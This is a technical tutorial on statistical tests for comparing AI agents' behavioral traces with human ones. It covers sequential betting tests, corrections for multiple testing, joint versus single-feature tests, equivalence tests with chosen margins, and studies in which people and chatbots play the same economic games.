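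Suppose g is 1/2 for traces that a classifier labels "agent" and −1/2 for the rest, and the stake is always 0.5. The wealth grows by 50% when the classifier labels both traces in a pair correctly, falls by 50% when it gets both wrong, and otherwise stays the same. Eight pairs in a row with both labels correct bring the wealth to 25.6, which is enough to reject.

A classifier with 70% accuracy in each group gets both labels right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%. The wealth reaches 20 after about 24 pairs on average. For an 80% chance of rejecting, the auditor should allow for roughly 30 pairs, or 60 traces, compared with 37 traces for the fixed test. But 37 is correct only if the auditor knows the accuracy in advance. An auditor who expects 60% accuracy would collect 153 traces for the fixed test. If the true accuracy is 90%, the betting test would usually stop after about ten pairs,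 or 20 traces.

In practice, the bettor learns g from the earlier pairs. Shekhar and Ramdas use the estimated witness function of an MMD test as g, and set the stake with a standard rule that starts at zero and adjusts after each round. This requires no separate training set or shuffling, but the first few bets earn little. When the scores vary a lot, the expected number of pairs grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the distributions, so halving Δ requires about four times as many pairs.

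The two traces in a pair may come from the same task, and the task can differ between pairs. The pairs must be independent, which in most audits means using a new person for each pair.

*Advanced Tutorial* (2025) describes a sequential test by Lhéritier and Cazals in which a classifier instead predicts the source of each new trace. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) also uses classifiers and multiplies "e-values", nonnegative quantities that average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth is a product of such values. An auditor whose budget runs out when the wealth is 12 can therefore raise more money, collect more traces and continue multiplying, whereas an auditor with an ordinary p-value of 0.08 can't simply add traces and test again.

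These betting tests never accept the null hypothesis. If the agent matches people exactly, the test will probably run forever, so the auditor needs to set a maximum number of traces. With enough traces, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. To avoid this, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) builds a tolerance into the null hypothesis, so the test's false-alarm guarantee also covers small changes in a model's behavior.

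### Which test for which sample size

The guide below counts independent traces, so ten traces from one person count as far fewer than ten. Its boundaries are rough and depend on the size of the difference. The guide is for detecting differences, but showing that an agent behaves similarly to people often takes more traces.

| Independent traces per group | Suitable test | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
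| Under 10 | Permutation test of one feature chosen in advance | Detects only differences well over one standard deviation, and with three per group can't reach p = 0.05 in a two-sided test |
| 10 to 50 | Permutation test of a few chosen features, or energy distance or MMD on those features, without splitting the data | At 50 per group, detects a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in a single feature |
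| 50 to 300 | MMD with several bandwidths, or a simple classifier scored by its predicted probabilities and retrained for every shuffle | Can find differences in spread, shape or order if the features capture them |
| Over 300 | Flexible classifier or deep kernel, with separate training and test sets | Can find differences that the auditor did not foresee |
| Not fixed in advance | Betting test, with a maximum number of pairs | Stops early if the difference is large, but needs more traces than a well-planned fixed test |

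## Testing many behavioral features at once

Even if an agent behaves exactly like people, an auditor who tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because the chance that none of the 20 tests gives one is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With 194 features, the number of topic categories in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, the auditor would expect about ten false alarms.

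The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the features tested. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by testing each of m features at level α/m. The chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each feature, which is at most m × α/m = α, no matter how the features are correlated.

The p-value threshold is 0.0025 for 20 features and about 0.00026 for 194. Since the smallest possible p-value from B random permutations is 1/(B + 1), the auditor needs at least 3,879 permutations to reach the second threshold. With 3,879, a feature counts as different only if no permutation gives a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. With 99,999, up to 24 permutations may do so, and the result depends less on which permutations happen to be drawn.

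### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an auditor tests eight features and gets the p-values below. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, in every row.

| Feature | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before submitting | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Pause after an error | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Words per message | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
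| Fields revisited | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Time to first click | 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Share of questions | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Typing errors | 0.41 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Use of the back button | 0.73 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five differences. With the Bonferroni correction, only the difference in the number of checks remains. The auditor can get the same answer by multiplying each p-value by eight and comparing the result with 0.05. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) points out that multiplying the p-values and also lowering the threshold would apply the correction twice.

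*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that checks p-values in order from smallest to largest. With eight features, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with α/8, the next with α/7, the next with α/6, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Here 0.004 and 0.007 are below their thresholds and 0.020 is not, so the test finds differences on two features.

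Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate under any correlation, as Bonferroni does. Suppose k of the eight features do not really differ. With probability at least 95%, all k of their p-values exceed 0.05/k. In that case, if the procedure reaches the smallest of them, it has rejected at most 8 − k other hypotheses, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k and the procedure stops without rejecting any of the k. Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni. One of Holm's examples has ten hypotheses, of which four are true, four are badly wrong and two are moderately wrong. Bonferroni rejects both moderately wrong ones 44% of the time, and Holm's method does so 57% of the time.

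*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) gives a method that starts from the largest p-value. The auditor compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/8, moves to the next smaller one until one passes, and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The first to pass is 0.024, the fourth smallest, so the auditor finds four differences. One is in words per message, although its p-value of 0.020 is above its own threshold of 0.0188.

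This procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the features declared different (counted as zero if no features are declared different). Benjamini and Hochberg proved this for independent tests, and later work extended the proof to some kinds of positive correlation. A more cautious version, valid for any correlation, divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This sum is about 2.7 for eight features, and with the lower thresholds no feature on this list would be declared different.

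### Verdicts and searches

Which error rate to control depends on what the auditor will do with the result. If a company will withdraw an agent because it deletes files more often than people do, a false alarm on that feature would make the decision wrong, so the auditor should control the family-wise error rate. A developer who wants a list of differences to fix can tolerate a few wrong entries, and controlling the false discovery rate gives a longer list. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) used Benjamini–Hochberg to control the false discovery rate across its 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits because the aim was to describe a pattern of effects.

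The conclusion that an agent differs from people on at least one feature is wrong only if no feature differs. In that case every rejection is a false alarm, so the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate, and controlling either one limits the chance of reaching this conclusion wrongly.

Benjamini and Hochberg apply their method to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. The trial's report had claimed lower mortality with one treatment, based on a p-value of 0.0095. Three differences are significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, while their method adds a fourth and includes mortality. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that a few false positives would not overturn an overall judgment that one treatment is better. That seems right, but a decision based on mortality alone would still need the stricter Bonferroni threshold.

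Controlling the false discovery rate also lets an auditor with an interest in the result make a borderline feature significant by adding features on which the agent obviously differs. In the list of eight, the time to first click has a p-value of 0.045 and isn't significant. If the auditor adds 25 features with obvious differences, such as details of the log format, that p-value moves to rank 30 of 33, its threshold rises to 0.0455, and it becomes significant. Bonferroni doesn't have this weakness, because adding features only lowers its threshold.

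Every correction covers one family of tests, and the auditor decides which tests belong to it. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares human and model writing on 20 features, for six models and three kinds of prompt, and corrects separately within each of the 18 combinations. If no feature differed and the combinations were independent, the chance of a false finding in at least one combination could still be as high as 60%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects its word-level tests within each comparison but not across domains, models and metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive only.

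*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports 2,496 tests in 16 families. Without correction for multiple testing, 1,798 were significant, compared with 1,400 using Holm's method and 1,347 using Bonferroni. Applying either correction changed the count far more than switching between the two.

### The Westfall–Young method

Behavioral features are often correlated. An agent that writes longer messages probably also takes longer over them. Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for every possible correlation, which costs power when features overlap. The Westfall–Young method uses the correlation in the data:

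1. Compute a statistic for every feature on a common scale, such as the absolute difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the pooled traces.
2. Shuffle the labels of whole traces, so that each trace keeps all of its feature values.
3. Recompute the statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each feature, count the shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as large as the feature's observed one. The usual formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1), turns this count b into an adjusted p-value.

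If all 20 features were copies of one another, the largest statistic would be the same as any single one, and the auditor would not need to correct for testing 20. If they formed four independent groups of near-copies, the threshold for a single p-value would be about 0.013 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that with very many tests, no method that applies a single threshold to all of them and controls the family-wise error rate can do noticeably better than the Westfall-Young procedure. The proof assumes that features are correlated only within small blocks and that few of them differ. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 features, the procedure found between 20% and 250% more of the real differences than Holm's method. The gain was largest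 with many, highly correlated features.

The method is valid for identifying which features differ if a condition called subset pivotality holds. Under this condition, the p-values of features that do not differ have the same joint distribution whether or not other features differ.

Westfall–Young can also help when traces are scarce. With five traces in each group, there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Bonferroni over 20 features requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, so it can never reject. Neither can Holm's method, whose first threshold is the same. Benjamini–Hochberg can reject only if at least four features reach the smallest p-value, since its fourth threshold is 0.01.

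Suppose instead that the agent and the people differ so much in their number of checks that no other feature gives an equally large statistic under any shuffle. Then only the observed assignment and its mirror image produce a maximum that large, so the adjusted p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, even though the auditor tested 20 features.

This advantage depends on using a statistic that measures how far apart the groups are. With ranks, every feature that completely separates the groups gets the same score. Each of the 20 features can separate them completely in two assignments, so up to 40 of the 252 assignments can tie with the observed one, giving an adjusted p-value as high as 0.16. The simplest remedy is to collect slightly more data. With six traces a side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0022, which is low enough for a Bonferroni correction over 20 features. Eight traces a side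 are enough for 194 features.

### One joint test or many single tests

An agent can match people on every feature separately and still combine the features differently. Suppose half of all people fill in a form quickly with few checks, and the other half fill it in slowly with many. Suppose also that an agent works quickly in half of its runs and makes many checks in half of its runs, but its speed is unrelated to how many checks it makes.

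| Combination | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, few checks | 50% | 25% |
| Fast, many checks | 0% | 25% |
| Slow, few checks | 0% | 25% |
| Slow, many checks | 50% | 25% |

Testing speed and checks separately will never reveal this difference, however many traces the auditor collects. A joint test of both features can detect it easily, because half of the agent's runs show a combination that no person shows. On an equal mix of human and agent traces, a classifier that flags this combination as the agent's would be right 75% of the time.

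Joint tests are not always more powerful, though. The table shows the number of traces per group needed for 80% power to detect a difference in at least one feature. As in the earlier example, the features are independent and normally distributed, and any that differ do so by half a standard deviation.

| Features that differ | One joint test | Single tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 130 | 107 |
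| 1 of 100 | 325 | 150 |
| 10 of 10 | 13 | 25 |

Testing each feature separately works better than a joint test when the agent differs clearly from the population on one feature, but worse when it differs slightly on all of them. An auditor who doesn't know which to expect can run both kinds of test and split the 5% significance level equally between them.

Simulated survey respondents often differ from real ones in their combinations of answers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six language models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys while playing people with given attributes. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one across all the answers. Their score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A score of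 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Language models, each question's answers corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
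| Each question drawn separately from human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Correcting the language models' answers to match the human distribution on every question closed only part of the gap. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical models to the same respondents they used for scoring, which gave those models an advantage. Still, the result shows that two groups can match perfectly on each of 100 questions and differ clearly overall. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found the same in experiments where people choose between options with several attributes. Language models matched people's choices fairly well on single attributes but not consistently on whole options.

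An auditor can also compare correlations between features. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) checks whether the same pairs of survey questions are correlated and whether the correlations are equally strong. However, the correlations have to be computed across individuals. Kumagae and Kaneko examined a score based on averages for demographic groups. Real people scored 0.995, and respondents whose answers were drawn separately for each question scored 0.994. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members breaks up each individual's combination of answers but doesn't change the group averages, so the score stays the same.

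### Testing jointly, then locating the difference

A common plan is to run one joint test at the 5% level and test single features only if it rejects. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% if the agent matches people on every feature, but not if there is a real difference. For example, if one of 20 features differs greatly and the other 19 match, the joint test will almost always reject. Testing those 19 at the 5% level then has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The single-feature tests therefore need their own correction for multiple testing.

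*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) applies this plan to groups instead of features. For each of 30 tasks, it uses an overall test to check for any difference among the groups, which are people and six language models. Where there is a difference, pairwise tests show which groups differ. Holm's method corrects the p-values at both stages.

Closed testing is a stricter way to find which features differ. The auditor declares a feature different only if every joint test on a set containing that feature rejects at the 5% level. With three features, four tests must reject: the test on the feature alone, the two tests that pair it with another feature, and the test on all three. One of the joint tests covers exactly the features that truly do not differ, and it falsely rejects at most 5% of the time. None of those features can be declared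 different unless that test rejects, so the chance of wrongly declaring any feature different is at most 5%. With 20 features, each one belongs to 524,288 sets, so auditors need shortcuts. Holm's method is the shortcut when every joint test is a Bonferroni test.

Sometimes the joint test rejects but no single-feature test does, as would happen with speed and checks in the example. The auditor can then test pairs of features, but 20 features form 190 pairs, so these tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons. If no pair shows a significant difference, the auditor can conclude only that the groups differ in some combination of features not yet identified.

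### Hidden multiplicity

None of these corrections covers tests that the auditor ran but did not report. An auditor who tries four kernels on three feature sets, with and without the longest traces, has run 24 tests. If the tests were independent and each run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. The chance is lower in practice because the tests share data, but it is still well above 5%. The auditor can correct for these choices by repeating the whole search on every shuffle, as aggregated kernel tests do.

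People who hope to show a match have the opposite incentive, which is to get a nonsignificant result. Suppose a developer makes ten equally poor versions of an agent, and a test has 80% power to detect each version's difference from people. If the developer tests each version on fresh traces and reports the one with the largest p-value, the chance of a nonsignificant result is 89%. A Bonferroni correction would raise that chance because it lowers the significance threshold.

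Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much a simulation's results depend on how it is set up. He simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were presented. The real people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate version gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed that to −0.18.

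Cummins also split the human data in half many times and compared the error of each version of the simulation with the error of using one half to predict the other. On average, 45% of versions had a lower error than the human half, and at least one version did in 99.7% of splits. A developer who chose a version after seeing the results could therefore almost always report a simulation that was "better than a human sample". Versions that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. When he reanalyzed a well-known earlier study in 66 ways, the correlation between human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

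### Preregistration and fresh data

Preregistration means recording the plan before seeing the results. For a behavioral test, the plan should specify the agent's version, prompt and settings, the features, the statistic, the unit to shuffle, the rules for excluding traces, and the family of tests with its correction for multiple testing. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an agent that helps people reflect on decisions, also specified in advance how to interpret each possible outcome, which makes it harder to explain any result favorably afterward.

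An auditor can include exploratory features in a test plan if the plan identifies them as exploratory. In the study of design meetings, the Bonferroni correction covered five confirmatory measures of behavior but not a sixth, directiveness, which was exploratory. A low p-value on an exploratory feature is a reason to test that feature again on new traces.

Auditors can also set aside part of the data for confirmation, keeping all of a person's traces in the same part. They can then search the first part freely and test only the most promising features on the second, but splitting the data can reduce power. With 100 independent traces per group and a difference of half a standard deviation in one of 20 features, testing every feature on all the data with a Bonferroni correction has 70% power. Searching one half and testing the best two features on the other has at most 60% power, even if the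 search always picks the right feature. For a fixed list of features, it is better to use all the data and correct for multiple tests. Holding out data is worth the lost power when the search has no fixed list, for example when the auditor invents features while reading traces.

Fresh traces don't help if the developer has tuned the agent on the features the auditor tests, so the auditor should keep some features, and preferably some whole tasks, out of tuning. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that agents tuned to match chosen process features came close to people on those features but largely lost this advantage on other tasks.

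## Showing that an agent is close enough

Suppose an agent differs from people by half a standard deviation on some feature. With 20 traces from each, a t-test, the standard test for a difference in means, misses this difference about two times in three. A developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference", but only because the sample was small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

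With large samples, by contrast, a test for differences can fail an agent over a difference too small to matter for most purposes. With about 6,300 traces per group, for example, a test has 80% power to detect a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation. Hardly any agent matches people exactly, so almost every agent will fail once the auditor has enough traces.

An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses, so its null hypothesis is that the groups differ by at least a stated margin. Rejecting it supports the claim that they are close, and a type I error is a false claim of closeness. Small or noisy samples make the null hypothesis harder to reject, so a developer can no longer get a favorable result by collecting too little data.

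### Two one-sided tests

For a single feature, the usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. Suppose 100 agent runs average 5.7 checks before submitting and 100 people average 6.0, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The auditor has decided in advance that a difference of less than one check is negligible.

1. Compute the standard error of the difference: √(2²/100 + 2²/100) = 0.283.
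2. Test whether the agent makes at least one check fewer than people: (−0.3 + 1)/0.283 = 2.47, which gives p = 0.007.
3. Test whether the agent makes at least one check more: (−0.3 − 1)/0.283 = −4.60, which gives p < 0.001.
4. Claim equivalence if both p-values are below 0.05, and report the larger one, 0.007.

Running two tests requires no correction for multiple testing. If the true difference is outside the margin, it is on one side only, and the test for that side wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. The auditor can reach the same verdict by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference, here −0.77 to 0.17, lies entirely between −1 and 1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end corresponds to a 5% test.

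The table shows what happens to the same averages with other sample sizes.

| Traces per group | p-value for a difference | p-value for equivalence | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.14 | −1.37 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.007 | −0.77 to 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | < 0.001 | −0.45 to −0.15 |

With 20 traces, the ordinary test gives its largest p-value, even though the evidence that the agent matches the reference population is weakest. With 1,000, the agent differs significantly from the population but also passes the equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that both results can be true, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

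Narrower margins require more traces. According to Lakens, a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, as in this example, takes 70 traces per group for 80% power, while 0.2 takes 429 and 0.1 takes 1,713. These figures assume no true difference. If the agent really differs by 0.25 standard deviations, the auditor needs about 198 traces per group instead of 70.

The size of the human sample also limits how narrow the margin can be. With 20 people and a standard deviation of 2, uncertainty about the human average alone extends the interval by 0.74 checks on each side, so no number of agent runs can show that the agent is within a smaller margin. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate this limit in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* for simulated experiments, which measure how much a treatment changes people's answers. The human experiment needs more than about 136 people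 per condition before any simulation can pass at a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 540 at a margin of 0.1.

An agent can also fail by being better than people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, has an equivalence version meant to reject a model that differs from the humans, even if it is better. A non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model is not worse, needs substantially fewer items. It suits a buyer who wants good annotations, but not an auditor who wants an agent to make mistakes as people do.

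To claim equivalence on every one of 20 features, an auditor can test each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. If the agent is outside the margin on even one feature, the test of that feature limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. However, the combined test can have low power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an agent that matches people on every feature passes all 20 only about 1% of the time.

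### Kernel equivalence tests

An agent that makes six checks on every run would easily pass the test above, because it concerns only the average. Liu and Gandy instead test whether the whole distributions are close. Their null hypothesis is that the MMD between the agent and the people is at least θ. Shuffling labels can't provide the threshold, because the groups differ under this null hypothesis and so their traces are not exchangeable.

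Their first test uses a normal approximation. If M is the observed MMD, N the total number of traces and s an estimate of the variability of M², the statistic is

√N (M² − θ²) / s.

The auditor claims equivalence at the 5% level if the statistic is below −1.645. In very large samples, an agent exactly at the margin passes 5% of the time. But M² is close to normally distributed only when the two distributions are clearly different. When they are identical, M² follows a skewed distribution. The normal approximation is also poor when they are nearly identical, as they are for an agent exactly at a small margin. The estimate s can also be too low, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Either problem can raise the rate of false equivalence claims above 5%.

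The second test avoids the approximation by using the triangle inequality, which holds because MMD is a distance. If Q is the agent's true distribution, P the people's, and Qₙ and Pₘ the recorded samples, then

MMD(Q, P) ≤ MMD(Q, Qₙ) + MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) + MMD(Pₘ, P).

The middle term is the observed M. The other two are sampling errors, which the auditor can't compute without knowing the true distributions but can estimate with a bootstrap:

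1. Draw n traces with replacement from the agent's n traces, and compute the MMD between this new sample and the original one.
2. Do the same for the people's traces and add the two values.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums, η.
4. Claim equivalence if M + η is below θ.

If M is 0.10 and η is 0.15, the data support a margin of 0.3 but not one of 0.2. The test is conservative because it allows for the worst case, in which both sampling errors make the measured difference as small as possible. This rarely happens, so the rate of false claims is usually below 5%, and some agents within the margin fail the test.

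Liu and Gandy ran each simulation 100 times. Their most detailed results are for a related version of the tests, which compares one sample with a distribution whose formula is known. They used 200 observations from a normal distribution and set the margin to match a shift in the mean of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6 standard deviations. The normal test produced too many false findings of closeness near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap test controlled its error rate but detected true closeness less often. In a 50-dimensional model with 500 observations, both tests controlled their error rates, and the normal test again had more power.

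The MMD versions behaved similarly on normally distributed data. The researchers then tried a harder case, comparing images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s, each stored as 784 numbers. The normal test again produced too many false claims, while the bootstrap test did not. With only 100 repetitions, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these simulations can reveal large failures but not small ones. The bootstrap test still looks safer for comparing agent traces with human ones, because traces tend to be complicated and human traces tend to be few.

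### Where the margin comes from

The best basis for a margin is the decision that depends on the result. Suppose each check in the form-filling example sends a request to a server, and the developer would have to buy a second server if real users averaged one check more than the simulated ones. The margin would then be one check. In medicine, a margin can be based on what patients report. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm scale for back pain, on which patients start to call themselves "slightly better" at a difference of 9 mm.

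Without such an anchor, an auditor can measure how much groups within the reference population differ from each other and compare the agent's score with this reference-to-reference baseline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored separate groups of people against each other in this way to show how far simulated customers fell short. Researchers who compare simulated users with chat logs can likewise get a baseline by comparing real users with each other.

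Turning the baseline into a margin is harder. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced human annotators one at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured the change in agreement within the group. Their margin was a fraction of the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people. Both of their results are shaky. On ratings of political statements, the model failed (p = 0.155) although it changed average agreement only from 0.098 to 0.100, and the margin averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across ten runs. On film ratings, the model passed (p = 0.004), but that p-value tended to fall as the researchers drew more bootstrap samples, which add no information about the annotators.

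A baseline from random halves of one population has a more serious flaw, because the true difference between the halves is zero. With a standard deviation of 2 checks, the means of the two halves differ by 0.32 checks on average in a group of 100 people, and by 0.03 in a group of 10,000. A margin set this way depends on the number of people, not on how much difference is tolerable. Comparing people recorded in different months, or the same people on two occasions, gives a baseline that doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows.

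The third option is to use the smallest margin that the study can establish with a given power. Lakens suggests this when there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin. With 100 people per group and 80% power, the margin is 0.414 standard deviations. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) justifies a margin of 0.2 partly because 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. Liu and Gandy apply the idea to MMD by adding the 95th and 80th percentiles of the bootstrapped sampling error, which gives at least 80% power if the distributions are identical. In their MMD simulations the power was close to 100%, so the margin was wider than necessary. Such margins make the test feasible, but they are wider for smaller samples and give no reason to think that the tolerated difference is harmless.

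An MMD margin is also hard to interpret, as Liu and Gandy acknowledge. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.5 apart, the MMD is 0.22 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 but 0.05 with bandwidth 10, so the same difference would exceed a margin of 0.1 in one case and fall within it in the other. With bandwidth 1, the MMD is also 0.22 when the means are equal but the standard deviation is about 60% larger in one group. If the kernel depends only on whether two runs ended in the same action, an agent that deletes a file in 7% of runs would pass with a margin of 0.1, even when no person ever does so. One way to make the margin easier to interpret is to alter the human traces by a tolerable amount, for example by removing one check from each, and compute the MMD between the altered traces and the originals.

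Even a reasonable margin can be too easy to meet. Shao and colleagues reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions of 156 treatment effects in survey experiments. At a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, 58 predictions passed, but a dummy that always predicts no effect also passed in 42 of those cases. In the other 16, only GPT-4 passed, whereas a simulation that doesn't respond to the treatment would be expected to produce fewer than two such cases. GPT-4 therefore had some ability to predict treatment effects, but the count of 58 greatly overstated it. An auditor can run the same check by putting a deliberately crude agent through the equivalence test.

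### Margins chosen after seeing the data

An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always find equivalence, for example by calling a difference of 0.8 checks negligible when the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.17. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, show that the rate of false equivalence claims rises with the correlation between the margin and the data, and that the test is valid if the two are independent. A margin chosen late can be acceptable if it comes from an established standard. They describe how US regulators judged an inhaled insulin by the usual margin for insulins when its makers had set none.

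Choosing a margin in advance doesn't make it sensible, though. Two trials of the stroke-prevention drug ximelagatran met the margin of 2 percentage points that their designers had set beforehand. Regulators later called the margin too generous and refused to approve the drug, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. In the example, the auditor would state with 95% confidence that the averages differ by less than 0.77 checks, and each reader could decide whether that is close enough. Critics object that an identical second study would confirm equivalence at such a margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is useful because it limits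 the loss from a decision, whether or not a repeat study would confirm it. Their argument is convincing when several people will use the result for different purposes. The auditor still has to fix the confidence level in advance, unless they compute the bounds from e-values, which allow them to choose the level later.

### Bounding accuracy or AUC

A margin on a classifier's accuracy is easier to understand than one on the MMD. Suppose 400 held-out traces come half from the agent and half from people, and a classifier labels 208 of them (52%) correctly. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its accuracy is 0.52 + 1.645 × 0.025, or about 56%. The auditor can claim that this classifier's accuracy is below 60%, but not that it is below 55%. An AUC of 0.52 on the same traces would have an upper limit of about 0.57. If the classifier is only guessing, the auditor needs about 620 independent held-out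 traces for an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is below 55%. Researchers have also applied an equivalence test to human judgments of simulated students.

The upper limit applies only to the discriminator that the auditor tested. Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma agent that tosses a coin every round. With enough traces, the upper limit for a logistic regression on the ten separate choices would come as close to 50% as the auditor likes, yet a classifier that counts switches almost always recognizes the agent. The best possible judge is at least as accurate as any one discriminator, and may be more accurate. Requiring several different discriminators to stay below the margin makes the claim stronger, and it needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason as with 20 features.

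A bound on the MMD limits how well many discriminators can distinguish the agent from the population, but not all of them. For example, an agent that replays one of 10,000 recorded human traces has an MMD from the population of about 0.01 or less with a Gaussian kernel, so it would pass at almost any practical margin. But a judge with a copy of the recordings could recognize every one of its runs.

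## Experiments in which people and AI agents do the same tasks

The most controlled comparisons come from experiments in which recruited people and AI agents do the same tasks. The researchers know which traces came from an agent, and they can give both groups the same instructions and interface. This removes many of the differences in task and setup that a classifier could otherwise use to tell the groups apart. In Choudhary and colleagues' study, the human recordings came from CAPTCHA puzzles and the agent recordings came from other web tasks, so the researchers had to check whether their classifier was only recognizing typing, which the puzzles don't require. They retrained it on 14 features that don't depend on the task, and it detected agents just as well.

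The results apply only to the tasks and people in the experiment. Behavior in a one-minute card game is weak evidence of how someone books a flight. Most participants are students or paid online workers who know they are in a study.

### Economic games and personality questions

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024), an early large-scale comparison, gave two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a personality questionnaire and six economic games. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Each chatbot played each role in 30 separate sessions. The human data came from 19,719 people who had taken the questionnaire online and 88,595 people, mostly students in classrooms, who had played the games.

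The test draws one action at random from the chatbot's sessions and one from the human data. The action that is more common among people wins, and equally common actions tie. The researchers made 10,000 such draws and also ran the test with both actions drawn from the human data. The table gives averages over the eight game roles.

| Player matched against a random person | Wins | Ties | Losses |
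|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| Another person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| ChatGPT-3 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |

By this rule, ChatGPT-4 passed and ChatGPT-3 failed. But a perfect copy of the human population would score the same as "another person", so ChatGPT-4's higher score suggests that its behavior differed from people's.

This is because the rule rewards typical actions. Suppose people answer a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A random person wins 31% of draws and loses 31%, while an agent that always answers A wins half of its draws and ties the rest. ChatGPT-4 did this as the proposer in the ultimatum game, where one player offers a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. It offered an even split, the most common human offer, in every session, so it won 66.1% of draws and tied the rest. Mei and colleagues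 acknowledge in a footnote that a judge who knew the chatbot's habits could use this consistency to identify it.

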